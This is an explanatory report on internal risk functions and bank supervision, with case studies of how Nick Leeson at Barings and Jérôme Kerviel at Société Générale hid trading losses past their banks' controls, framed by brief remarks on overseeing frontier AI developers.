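# Whether internal risk functions and regulators catch failures at AI developers before harm is done

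## How internal controls and supervision are meant to catch failures

Companies whose mistakes can hurt outsiders usually rely on two safeguards. Inside the company, employees in control functions, such as risk management, compliance and internal audit, check or limit the people who take risks. Outside the company, a public authority watches what it does and can order changes. Banks have had both safeguards for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to build control functions, and some policy writers want governments to supervise these developers much as they supervise banks.

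The test of internal controls and supervision is whether a firm's own checkers, or a public authority, can find an internal failure before it causes a loss. Banks offer a longer record than AI developers, because several have failed badly and investigators have examined their files afterwards. But inquiry reports show mostly the checks that failed, since mistakes that are caught quickly don't lead to public inquiries. Studies of many firms at once correct for part of this bias.

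Outsiders can be harmed when an AI developer trains a model, tests it, uses it internally (for example, to write the company's own software) or releases it to customers, so all four stages need checking. The tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or how it behaves, often by giving it tools and a task. A model with tools and internet access during a test could break into a stranger's computer, and a check only at release would come too late. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers model the risks and set thresholds before the final training run, leaving only measurement and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers to be done during training and preparation for release. It also recommends a named owner for each risk, board oversight and an independent audit function.

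### Segregation of duties

The simplest internal control is segregation of duties, the rule that nobody records or checks an activity they carry out. For example, if one clerk can add suppliers, approve invoices, send payments and record them in the books, he can invent a supplier and pay himself. The books will still match the bank statement because he recorded the payment himself.

A company can divide the work of paying suppliers among four people. One adds suppliers, a second approves invoices after confirming that the goods arrived, and a third releases the money. The fourth, who can do none of those things, compares the bank statement with the ledger every month. A clerk who once did all of this alone would now need an accomplice to steal. The monthly comparison also catches honest mistakes. If someone types an invoice for $9,100 as $91,000, the two records no longer match.

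The rule is appealing because it works before anyone suspects anything, and the checker doesn't have to be clever. But the duties have to be separated in practice as well as on the organisation chart. Two employees who share a password undo the separation, and so does a manager who covers both desks during a colleague's leave. The rule also does little about risks that everybody records correctly and nobody thinks dangerous, such as bad loans that a bank has entered correctly in its accounts.

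### The three lines

Companies need people whose specific job is to judge whether a correctly recorded risk is too large. Most large companies now arrange these people in what risk managers call the three lines, or three lines of defence.

| Line | Who | What they do | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Traders, lenders, product teams | Take the risk and manage it day to day | Heads of business, then the chief executive |
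| Second | Risk management, compliance | Set limits, monitor the first line, challenge it | Senior management; at large US banks the chief risk officer also reports to a board committee |
| Third | Internal audit | Test whether the controls work | The board of directors |

The second line's main tool is the risk limit, a ceiling on some measured risk. A breach should lead to either a reduction in that risk or a decision by someone senior.

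The last column of the table matters because a warning is useful only if the person who receives it acts on it. If the head of trading decides the risk manager's bonus, the risk manager has a reason to soften the report, and the head of trading can ignore it. The second line is part of management, so it always faces some of this pressure. Internal audit reports to the board so that bad news can reach directors without going through the executives it concerns.

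Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the three lines model to the late 1990s or early 2000s and says it became very popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

He also lists criticisms of this arrangement. Risk-takers earn more by taking risk than by reducing it. The second line often lacks the expertise to challenge them, and is so close to them that it can come to share their outlook, a problem known as capture. It may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. And when several people are responsible for catching a problem, each can assume that someone else is handling it.

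Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. He counts past scandals as weak evidence against the model and its popularity as weak evidence for it. Its popularity seems weaker evidence still, since a bank has good reason to adopt a structure its regulator recommends, whether or not it works.

### What US law requires of large banks

Parts of this structure are compulsory for large American banks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014) requires a bank holding company (the parent corporation of one or more banks) with assets of $100 billion or more to have a board risk committee. The committee must have no other function, meet at least quarterly and report directly to the full board. Its chair cannot be an employee, have been one in the previous three years, or be a close relative of a recent executive.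 At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

The company must also appoint a chief risk officer, who oversees company-wide risk limits and tells the committee about weaknesses and emerging risks. This officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and the company must set the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of the risks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the same two reporting lines at companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The rules for the largest companies also require segregation of duties. Whoever reviews the management of liquidity risk, the danger of running out of cash to meet obligations, must be independent of the managers who raise the funding.

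With two reporting lines, a chief executive cannot keep a warning from the directors by ignoring it, but the arrangement doesn't make the directors act on it. Wishnick argues in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that the rules for bank risk committees don't even direct them toward the purpose Congress set. Congress required these committees in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 in order to protect the soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system. The Federal Reserve's rules mostly cover procedure, such as approving policies, receiving reports and keeping records. Except for liquidity risk, they do not link the committee's duties to safety, soundness or stability. Wishnick read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banking organisations under the Federal Reserve and found no reference to any of those aims in ten of them.

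The omission matters because shareholders want banks to take more risk than the public does. Shareholders keep the gains when a bet pays off, but others share the losses when it fails badly. A run on one bank can spread to others, the deposit insurance fund pays out, and the central bank makes emergency loans. The difference grows as a bank nears insolvency, because its shareholders then have little left to lose on a risky bet.

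Wishnick's example is Lehman Brothers, the Wall Street firm that collapsed in 2008. As its position worsened, Lehman raised its firm-wide risk limit several times, and the examiner in its bankruptcy concluded that its leaders had disregarded what the firm's own risk systems showed. A better measuring system can't easily fix this problem, because the people with authority knew about the measurements and took on more risk anyway.

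### What supervisors do

If directors may rationally accept more risk than the public would, there is a case for an outside check, which includes both rules and supervision. The authority publishes a rule in advance, and it applies in the same words to every firm in a class. Supervision is the continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand information and use discretion. For example, a rule requires large banks to have a risk committee, but a supervisor has to find out whether the committee at a particular bank understands the reports it receives. Supervisors do most of this work out of public view.

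Bank supervisors collect regular reports, some of them daily at the largest banks, and meet with directors, executives and specialists. They also conduct examinations, reading internal documents and questioning staff. The standard interval between examinations is 12 months for state-chartered banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. Well-capitalised and well-rated banks with less than $6 billion in assets can now go 18 months, according to the law firm Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). The previous limit was $3 billion.

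When examiners find a weakness that a bank must correct, they issue a supervisory finding. In the United States this is usually a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the bank's board. A final rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective on 2 November 2026, limits when two of the federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, may issue one. The bank must have violated a banking law, or departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation with serious financial consequences. Those consequences need not have happened yet. It is enough that examiners could reasonably expect the departure to cause material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Enforcement action over an unsafe practice has a higher bar, because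 the harm must be likely or have already happened. For lesser matters, examiners can offer an observation, which does not bind the bank.

Supervisors have mostly tested how a bank manages its risks, and only occasionally the individual risks. A large bank has far more loans and trades than any team of examiners could recheck, and its own staff know the positions better. Also, if an examiner approved each trade, the bank could blame the examiner for the losses. So examiners ask who sets the limits, who learns of a breach and whether internal audit has tested the system, and they go deeper into the data where the answers worry them. This approach is efficient because one bad process can lead to a thousand bad loans, but it has a known weakness: a bank with orderly processes can still hold a dangerous position.

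American supervisors are now shifting some of their attention from procedures back to financial risks. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) instructs Federal Reserve examiners to put material financial risks first and not to focus excessively on procedures and documentation that pose no material risk to the firm. The two agencies behind the November rule have the same priority. Some commenters on their proposal objected that weak policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial trouble, and that banks might improve their financial results at the expense of controls. The agencies answered that the commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisory experience.

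That exchange settles little. A missing control causes no loss until something happens that it would have prevented, so an examiner who must first make a case about financial harm will sometimes have to wait or argue from a forecast. But examiners have limited time, and reviewing documentation leaves them less of it for the balance sheet. Much will depend on how broadly they read "reasonably foreseeable".

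### Five steps to a catch

Whoever does the checking, a catch requires the same five steps. The invented supplier from the payments example can serve again.

1. A signal exists, meaning some evidence that a person inside or outside the firm could see before the loss. The new supplier has the same bank account as an employee.
2. Someone notices it. An accounts assistant, comparing two lists, sees the match.
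3. Someone understands it. The assistant realises that this is probably theft and not a typing error.
4. Someone escalates it, which means passing it to a person with the authority to stop the activity.
5. That person acts before the money has gone.

Each step fails for different reasons. Where nobody keeps records, there are no signals to notice. People overlook signals when there are too many, and misread them when they lack expertise or when such signals usually have an innocent explanation. Escalation fails when the person reporting a problem is afraid, or when nobody is sure who should decide. Supervisors can also be unsure who should decide. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that she would regroup the Fed's supervisory work under five regional leaders. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman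 Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), she said that a proliferation of committees had delayed action and made it unclear who was accountable.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding a chain of five steps is. All the percentages in it are invented. Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

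If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, a firm therefore catches 59% of its failures. To catch 90%, it would need each step to work about 98% of the time. If escalation works only half the time and the other four steps stay at 90%, the firm catches 33%. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that to only 50%, so the firm would gain more from fixing escalation than from improving the other steps.

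A second checker helps only to the extent that it works independently of the first. Suppose two checkers each catch 60% of failures. If they are fully independent, so that the second is no more likely to miss a failure because the first missed it, both miss 16% of failures (0.4 × 0.4) and together they catch 84%. If the second checker only reads the first one's report, together they still catch only 60%. Most real arrangements fall in between. A second checker who looks at some of the raw evidence, and so finds a quarter of what the first missed, brings the total to 70%. Even checkers who never read each other's work can miss the same failures if both depend on figures that the first line supplies.

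Under the memorandum by Guynn and Williams, Federal Reserve examiners should not retest a bank's correction of a weakness if internal audit has already confirmed it. They should review the auditors' work and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it. They do their own testing only if the bank has no internal audit function, if supervisors have judged that function ineffective, or if it has not confirmed the correction. They also should not wait to see whether the correction lasts; if it doesn't, they issue a new finding. This avoids duplicate work and probably loses little when the audit function is good. When the function is poor and supervisors have not yet recognised this, the examiners' review adds less protection than a separate test would. How much less depends on how much examiners can tell from the auditors' papers.

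The chance of catching a failure also depends on how often examiners visit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure is visible for three months before it causes a loss, and that each examination is a single visit on a date unrelated to the failure. A visit would fall within those three months 25% of the time if examiners came every 12 months, and about 17% of the time if they came every 18 months. Regular reports and meetings are partly meant to cover the time between visits, but the firm prepares the reports, so they help only if they show signs of the failure.

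Nobody knows the true percentages for banks or AI developers, and nobody can work them out from a single disaster. But investigators can often establish which step in the chain failed. The rest of this report identifies that step in each case, starting with Barings in 1995.

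## Barings, 1995: one man traded and kept the books

Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures office in Singapore, lost about £827 million on unauthorised trades. Closing his positions brought the total loss to £927 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's recorded capital, which absorbs losses before creditors do, at about £350 million. Other accounts give figures of up to £560 million, still far below the loss.

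Two official inquiries examined the collapse. The Board of Banking Supervision, chaired by the Governor of the Bank of England, published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in London in July 1995. In October, the accountants Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, inspectors for Singapore's finance ministry, published their report. The reports largely agree about what Leeson did, but not about how his superiors behaved.

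Barings sent Leeson to Singapore in 1992 to manage settlement, the back-office work of recording trades, checking them and moving the money. He soon qualified to trade on the local exchange, SIMEX. According to Kuprianov's *Derivatives Debacles* (1995), Barings then made him general manager and head trader but left him in charge of settlement.

Barings had authorised Nick Leeson to trade for the bank only by arbitrage in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. When a contract on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares cost slightly less in Singapore than in Osaka, he was supposed to buy it in Singapore and sell it in Osaka. The two trades offset each other, so a fall in share prices should have cost Barings almost nothing. Instead he bet on which way prices would move. He also sold options, which brought in cash at once but could cost far more if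 prices moved sharply. Japanese shares fell after an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, and he bought Nikkei futures on a huge scale.

Kuprianov gives the hidden losses for each period, taken from the Board's report. The last column adds them up.

| Period | New hidden loss (£ million) | Running total (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 | 2 |
| 1993 | 21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 185 | 208 |
| January and February 1995 | 619 | 827 |

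### How control of settlement hid the losses

When a trader buys a futures contract, the exchange records the trade. The firm's settlement staff also record it, assign it to an account and compare their books with the exchange's. They pay margin, the deposit the exchange requires on open positions, and pay in more as a position loses money. A losing trade therefore leaves evidence in the firm's records and in its cash payments. Leeson controlled both, whereas most firms give these jobs to people who don't trade.

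Leeson's main tool was account 88888, which was opened in July 1992. Its official purpose was to net out small trading errors. He told his clerks to leave it out of their reports to London. He then booked his unauthorised trades there, along with any positions unmatched at the end of the day, so that the accounts London saw looked balanced.

The same account let him fake profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official arbitrage account sells something worth £100 to account 88888 for £110. The official account shows a gain of £10 and account 88888 a loss of £10. Barings has earned nothing, but managers in London see only the gain.

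He also had to hide the balance on account 88888 whenever someone might look at it. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* (2003), a barristers' summary of a High Court ruling on the Singapore office's audits, describes his methods. In 1992 he had London send a payment, which arrived on 1 October, and he recorded it as received on 30 September. From February 1993 he had his staff make false entries at most month-ends and reverse them the next day. At some month-ends he used the cash from selling options to reduce the recorded loss.

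Leeson could make false entries in the books, but he still needed money to pay the exchange. SIMEX required the Singapore office to collect considerably more margin from its customers than it had to pass on, and at first he used the surplus. By early 1994 the surplus was no longer enough, so he began asking London for dollars without linking the requests to particular customers.

A settlement team that didn't report to Leeson could have uncovered this in several ways. It would have seen that account 88888 appeared in the exchange's records but not in the reports to London. If it had looked for the customer behind the account, it would have found none. It would also have noticed month-end credits with no matching bank payments, and requests for cash that the reported positions didn't explain.

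The High Court judge held that having one person run both trading and settlement was usual at small Singapore brokers and added only minimally to the risk of unauthorised trading. But he was deciding what an auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, and he found Barings at fault for not supervising Leeson's settlement department. He concluded that ordinary diligence by the office's part-time finance director would have prevented or detected the fraud. So a small office could perhaps have managed without fully separating the two jobs if somebody had checked Leeson's work.

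Giving the bookkeeping to a separate team on paper might not have helped, because the Singapore inspectors found that Leeson dominated his staff and that they did what he told them. Traders have also hidden large losses at banks that did separate trading from bookkeeping, including Société Générale in 2008.

### The audit of 1994

Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in July and August 1994. According to the Singapore inspectors, the auditors had heard before the trip that Leeson was too dominant, that his supervisor, Simon Jones, let him do as he liked, and that senior clerks probably wouldn't speak up if something was wrong. The auditors warned in their report that Leeson could override the controls, because he could start a transaction and then have it recorded as he wished. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted the report's phrase "excessive concentration of powers". The auditors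 recommended that Leeson stop running the back office, that an independent risk and compliance officer monitor the trading, and that the group treasury in London review how much money the Singapore office needed.

Leeson saw the recommendations and told Ron Baker, the head of derivatives trading, that he could handle the situation. The Independent reported that managers then did not make the change, partly because they were rivals for control of the operation. The audit had also given them a reason not to upset Leeson, because it advised, in a passage The Independent quoted, that Barings could maintain its profits by keeping him as long as possible.

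In an early draft, the auditors recommended a more thorough test, comparing SIMEX's margin calls with the money that other Barings companies had sent to Singapore. Leeson objected that this was unnecessary and cumbersome, a senior manager agreed, and the auditors dropped it. They were reassured by their belief that those companies were doing their own reconciliations, but the Singapore inspectors found that there were none.

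The catch failed at the fifth of its five steps. The auditors noticed the weakness, understood it and reported it to people who could have removed it, but those people did not act. However, the auditors had found only the opportunity for fraud, and the comparison they dropped might have shown them the fraud itself.

### Cash without a reconciliation

Settlement staff in London could not match Leeson's requests for dollars to any trading records. The Board's report quotes a December 1994 message about his figures from Tony Railton, one of the settlement staff. Railton wrote that at best Leeson was requesting the right total with the wrong breakdown, and at worst it was "plain rubbish". London also had better evidence. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, a trade-press article, reports that London received a daily file of margin calls on all the Singapore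 trades, in which the inspectors found account 88888.

Senior managers knew that Barings' books didn't reconcile. Drawing on confidential papers prepared for the bank's administrators, Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* that the unreconciled sum grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, went to Singapore in October 1994 to question Leeson about his trading, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. In November Hawes suggested another visit, which did not happen until 6 February 1995.

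Meanwhile, Barings in London kept sending money, £760 million in all, which was more than twice the bank's capital on the Reserve Bank of Australia's figure. Leeson could forge records, but he still needed cash to keep his positions open. Anyone with authority over the payments could have stopped them until he explained what they were for. The clerks' doubts reached people with that authority, but they commissioned reports and planned visits instead of stopping the payments.

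### The missing receivable and the exchange's letters

In January 1995, while auditing the Singapore office's 1994 accounts, Coopers & Lybrand found a gap of 7.778 billion yen (about £50 million) between the office's ledger and SIMEX's statement. Leeson said an American broker, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed the money, but he had invented an option trade to hide the deficit on account 88888.

Leeson gave the auditors and his superiors several incompatible explanations of the item. He faxed the auditors a forged confirmation from the broker, which was headed "Nick and Lisa" because he had sent it from his home machine. Nobody contacted the broker directly, although Barings' credit staff thought the broker was worth only $2 million or $3 million. The auditors cleared the item on 3 February, a week after first meeting Leeson about it.

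News of the discrepancy reached the top of the bank, but with a harmless explanation. Eisenhammer (1995) reports in *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster* that the group finance director learned of it, as did James Bax, who headed the Singapore business, and Peter Norris, who ran the investment bank. Norris told Baker on 6 February that it was only an "operational error". The head of group risk control repeated that explanation to the management committee a week later, 13 days before the collapse.

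SIMEX had meanwhile been asking about account 88888 by number. In September 1993 it had sent a letter listing 15 breaches of its rules, with a trade ticket from the account enclosed. On 5 January 1995 it asked about a $100 million discrepancy in the account's margin. When no adequate answer came, a senior SIMEX official wrote to Jones on 11 January that Leeson's absence was no excuse and that Barings appeared to be financing a customer's positions, which the rules prohibited. In further letters on 16 and 27 January, the exchange raised the question of whether Barings could meet its obligations.

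Anyone at Barings who took these letters seriously could have uncovered the deception by asking who the customer was. When Hawes met SIMEX officials in February, he assured them that Barings knew about its positions and could pay. He believed that opposite positions in Osaka offset them. The Singapore inspectors called SIMEX negligent for accepting such assurances without checking them, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. SIMEX had noticed the problem and raised it with Barings, the firm that was deceiving it, but the people who replied had themselves been deceived.

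### Profits too large for the risk

Senior managers could see Leeson's reported profits all along. At one point they acknowledged that his arbitrage produced more than 60% of the revenue of Barings' derivatives business worldwide. Arbitrage between two exchanges normally earns little, because other traders can see the same price gap and close it. Managers should have investigated, because profits on that scale meant that Leeson had found something his competitors had missed, that he was taking more risk than he admitted, or that the figures were wrong.

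Managers admired Leeson and called him a "turbo arbitrageur". The bank's chairman, Peter Baring, had said that it was "not actually terribly difficult to make money" in the securities business. Managers also stood to gain from the profits. Barings set aside £102 million for bonuses in its draft accounts for 1994, and Kuprianov reports that Leeson was due £450,000 and Peter Baring expected £1 million. The people best placed to question the profits therefore had a reason not to, though the bonuses don't prove that anyone deliberately ignored problems.

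The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that the authorised business also helped hide the unauthorised trading. Genuine arbitrage between Singapore and Osaka involves large positions and large margin payments, so these alone did not look strange. Managers who didn't understand how margin worked could take the requests for cash as a sign that the trader was busy.

### The Bank of England

The Bank of England supervised the Barings group as a whole. The Securities and Futures Authority, another regulator, had the real expertise in securities but looked only at aspects of Barings' business in Britain, according to The Independent's *Barings report avoids central issue*.

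Bank supervisors limit how much of its capital a bank can have at stake in one place. Christopher Thompson, a senior official in the Bank of England's supervision division, informally exempted Barings from this limit on its dealings with the Osaka and Singapore exchanges. He also let Barings treat its banking and securities businesses as one, which allowed unlimited lending from one to the other. The Independent reported that neither concession was properly documented or authorised. The Board of Banking Supervision called the exemption an "error of judgement".

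An enforced limit would have restricted the cash Leeson needed. Barings would have had to explain to an outsider why Singapore needed so much money, which its own treasurer didn't know. But a limit helps only if the supervisor looks at the figures. The Singapore inspectors said that even the inaccurate return Barings filed for the last quarter of 1994 showed exposures above the limit, so the Bank of England had its own evidence and did not act on it.

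The Bank of England, like most supervisors, depended heavily on what Barings' managers told it. The managers believed Leeson, so even their honest answers about Singapore would have been wrong. The Board of Banking Supervision recommended that the Bank make more use of banks' internal audits and regularly ask the chairmen of their audit committees about control problems. Doing so might have brought the 1994 audit to a supervisor's attention months before the collapse. The Board was less enthusiastic about American-style examinations inside banks, whose benefits it considered unproven.

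More frequent statistics would probably not have been enough, because Barings suffered a quarter of its eventual gross losses on a single day. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that supervisors should concentrate on how a bank measures and controls its risks.

### Concealment or missing controls

Eddie George, the Governor of the Bank of England, held Leeson overwhelmingly responsible. The Independent quoted him calling the fraud "premeditated" and developed "with great care". His view has some merit. The High Court found that the procedures of the office's earlier auditors, Deloitte & Touche, would have caught any unauthorised trading except the kind Leeson practised, in which he fraudulently reduced the account's balance to zero.

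But the Board that George chaired also found a virtually total failure of risk controls at Barings. It said the business was not especially complex and that individuals had failed to do their jobs. The sequence of events supports that finding more than George's emphasis, because Leeson controlled settlement before he had any losses to hide. His concealment was also fairly easy to uncover. Railton arrived in Singapore with Hawes on 6 February and could not reconcile the accounts. Leeson avoided him for more than a week, then fled on 23 February, partway through their first proper meeting. Barings staff found account 88888 within hours.

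The High Court also blamed Barings' managers. It found Deloitte & Touche negligent over the 1992 and 1993 accounts, partly for accepting the payment Leeson backdated. But it held that by the end of April 1994 management's failings were so serious that the auditors' negligence no longer counted as a cause of the losses. It cut the damages for the first four months of 1994 by 80% because of Barings' own fault.

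The Singapore inspectors went further than the Board, accusing Norris and Bax of deliberately playing down the missing receivable and discouraging an independent investigation. Both men denied it, but the inspectors rejected their denials. The South China Morning Post reported that Singapore's authorities later found insufficient grounds for criminal charges against four people, including Bax. Norris received a three-year ban from working as a manager in the City of London. The evidence of incompetence is therefore much stronger than the evidence of a cover-up.

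The inquiries also disagreed about the Bank of England. The Board criticised the Bank's supervision but did not hold it responsible for the collapse. The Singapore inspectors accused the Bank of ignoring its own limits and obstructing their work, but their report did not mention the role of Singapore's central bank. Each inquiry was gentler with its own country's authority, although the Board left the section on supervision to its independent members.

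The inspectors thought that, until February 1995, timely action could probably have saved Barings. Kuprianov's figures make this plausible. On 6 February, the day Hawes and Railton arrived, the hidden losses were £253 million, less than the lowest estimate of the bank's capital. Closing such large positions would have added to the losses, because other traders would have moved prices against a forced seller. But Barings' London office kept sending money, and the losses grew by £574 million in three weeks.

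## Société Générale, 2008: alerts checked one by one

Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, kept trading apart from settlement, as Barings had not. It also had separate finance, risk and compliance departments. It still lost €4.9 billion on positions that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden until the bank discovered them in January 2008. Its staff had noticed something wrong with his trades dozens of times, but each time they dealt only with that anomaly.

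The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's own General Inspection department. A committee of independent directors oversaw the investigation and hired the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to diagnose the weaknesses in the controls. PwC relied on the inspectors' findings without checking that they were complete, and a criminal inquiry kept the inspectors from questioning some of the people involved.

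Kerviel traded turbo warrants, options that let customers bet on a price with borrowed money and that expire if the price crosses a set level. His desk was supposed to hedge these bets so that the bank had little exposure to the market. He began taking hidden positions in 2005. By the end of June 2007 he had bet €28 billion on a fall in share indices, and by the end of the year he had closed his index bets at a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing that position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

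### How offsetting trades hid the risk

A trader's net position is what remains after purchases and sales of the same thing cancel out. The gross position is the total size of all the trades, without offsetting. Banks have good reason to watch the net position on arbitrage desks. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) explains that the two sides of a genuine arbitrage leave little market risk.

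Kerviel exploited this by making real bets and entering false trades in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he buys €1 billion of index futures and records a fictitious sale of the same amount. The net position is zero, but the gross position is €2 billion. If the index falls by 5%, the real futures lose €50 million, the fictitious sale appears to gain €50 million, and the reported result is also zero. Each false trade reduces the net position while increasing the gross one, so the trick could not have hidden his activity from someone watching both.

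Kerviel's desk had a net limit of €125 million, which his manager checked satisfactorily. Kerviel's real position in January 2008 was almost 400 times that limit. The bank did not monitor gross positions, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a trade-press article. Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran the investment bank, said in *SG moves on from Kerviel* that the bank's limits were meant to manage market risk, not to detect fraud.

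A gross limit would have had to be generous, because legitimate arbitrage also involves large trades, but Kerviel's positions were far larger. Société Générale's inspectors reconstructed the desk's legitimate arbitrage in other banks' turbo warrants and found that it involved €916 million of futures in the whole second half of 2007. Kerviel's hidden position passed €30 billion in July of that year.

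Kerviel also had to keep anyone from confirming his false trades with the other party. He often gave the trades a start date well in the future, since banks normally confirm such trades only a few days before they take effect. He booked others with ClickOptions, a subsidiary whose positions the bank compared with its own once a month, or entered a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a counterparty's name. He then cancelled each trade before the check was due and entered a new one, and the bank had no check on cancelled trades.

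The inspectors identified 947 false trades of this kind and another 115 that hid profits or losses he had already made. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, which created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million and left no open position. At least nine times, he used accounting adjustments, which control staff checked only at the end of the month.

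### The people closest to Kerviel

The assistant who recorded Kerviel's trades belonged to the operations division and did not report to him, a separation Barings had lacked. But other departments took their questions about Kerviel to this assistant, who sometimes took them to Kerviel. In July 2007 the assistant passed on one of Kerviel's explanations unchanged, and the person who had asked received it as if it came from an independent department.

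The assistant also entered almost 15% of the false trades. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an e-mail with the figure €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, close to the hidden profit. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question him, and they left the matter to the courts. The separation of duties failed either because the two men cooperated or, if the assistant was not an accomplice, because he trusted the trader he was supposed to check.

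Kerviel's own managers were an even weaker check. His manager resigned in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody properly supervised the desk. Kerviel approved the March results of his main trading account himself. By the end of that month, his hidden position was about €5.5 billion. The replacement manager had no trading experience and did not use the tools for listing daily trades and explaining daily profits. Kerviel reported earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times the previous year's. He attributed €25 million of this to arbitrage that the inspectors think could have earned about €3 million.

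Kerviel has insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing. They denied this to investigators, and the bank's inspectors accepted the denial. Mediapart, a French news site, quotes a later report whose writer doubted the denial because of the growing number of alerts in 2007.

### The 74 alerts

Société Générale's inspectors counted as an alert any e-mail exchange in which control staff found an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They listed 74 between June 2006 and January 2008. They tied 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. Press coverage of the interim findings gave a total of 93, so the number depends on how alerts are counted. The table groups the 74 by the check that produced them.

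| Check | Department | Alerts | Directly linked | What staff accepted | Whether managers heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | Risk management | 25 | 2 | Recurring problems in recording trades | Kerviel's immediate superiors |
| Trading records against accounts | Operations and finance | 13 | 12 | Kerviel's explanations and corrections, even improbable ones | His superiors, who did not react |
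| Trading records against settlement records | Operations | 10 | 9 | Kerviel's word | No |
| Large changes in account balances | Finance | 7 | 0 | A match with internal management figures | Not stated |
| Details of new trades | Operations | 6 | 3 | Kerviel's word | No |
| Trades between group companies | Finance | 5 | 5 | A wrongly entered counterparty | No |
| Settlement and clearing | Operations | 4 | 4 | Unproven corrections by colleagues | Not stated |
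| Exposure to counterparties | Risk management and trading support | 2 | 2 | In January 2008, an answer nobody understood | Not stated |
| Brokers' fees | Operations | 1 | 1 | Fees that matched the invoices | No |
| Capital required by regulators | Finance | 1 | 1 | Nothing, in the end | Yes; this led to the discovery |

Staff broke the bank's procedures in only three cases. Most followed their instructions, which were to make two sets of figures agree. They seldom tested Kerviel's explanation, and they did not tell their superiors about the checks they made for 18 of the 39 directly linked alerts. Large discrepancies drew little extra scrutiny. In June 2007 the finance department found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion with ClickOptions and accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty.

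Société Générale's controls therefore failed mainly at the third of the five steps in catching a problem, which is understanding what the signal means. Escalation failed too, but some warnings reached people who could have stopped the trading. In April and May 2007, operations staff told the head of Kerviel's wider team and that manager's superior about anomalies that Kerviel had explained incoherently, but neither reacted.

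### Why the explanations seemed good enough

An employee who saw one of these alerts had reason to expect an innocent mistake, because trading volumes had doubled in a year, the operations staff were short-handed, and recording errors were common. When someone asked Kerviel about a strange trade, he cancelled or changed it, as an honest trader correcting a mistake would have done, and the discrepancy disappeared. The inspectors also found seven e-mails he had forged as evidence.

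PwC (2008) concluded that staff had confused clearing a discrepancy with checking whether the explanation for it was true. Kerviel also varied his methods so that he rarely had to explain himself to the same people. An employee who had seen one misplaced counterparty did not know that colleagues in another department had just accepted the same excuse.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much information employees lost by not combining the alerts. Suppose one trader in 1,000 is hiding positions, and such a trader is three times as likely as an honest one to trigger any given alert. After one alert, the chance that the trader is hiding positions is only 0.3%, so an employee who assumes an error will nearly always be right. After six independent alerts, the chance is about 42%. Real alerts are less independent, because a busy and disorganised desk produces many innocent ones, but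 a large enough number should still prompt someone to ask for proof.

No unit was responsible for counting the alerts. PwC found no systematic procedure for combining warnings and sending them to a sufficiently senior person. A group directive called for a daily analysis of whether risks, results and positions were consistent, but the bank's procedures did not properly reflect the directive, and nobody did the analysis for Kerviel's desk. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) also faults the division of controls among several units with imprecisely defined tasks.

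The deposits on Kerviel's futures, for example, appeared in a daily statement from the broker, which listed deposits by account. One account served only his main trading book, and in early November 2007 that book accounted for up to 60% of the deposits his division owed the broker. The staff who paid the deposits had to cover the total, and they didn't know the account was Kerviel's. A monthly breakdown of the financing costs went only to one manager, five levels above Kerviel, and not to his two closest managers, who might have recognised the figures as absurd.

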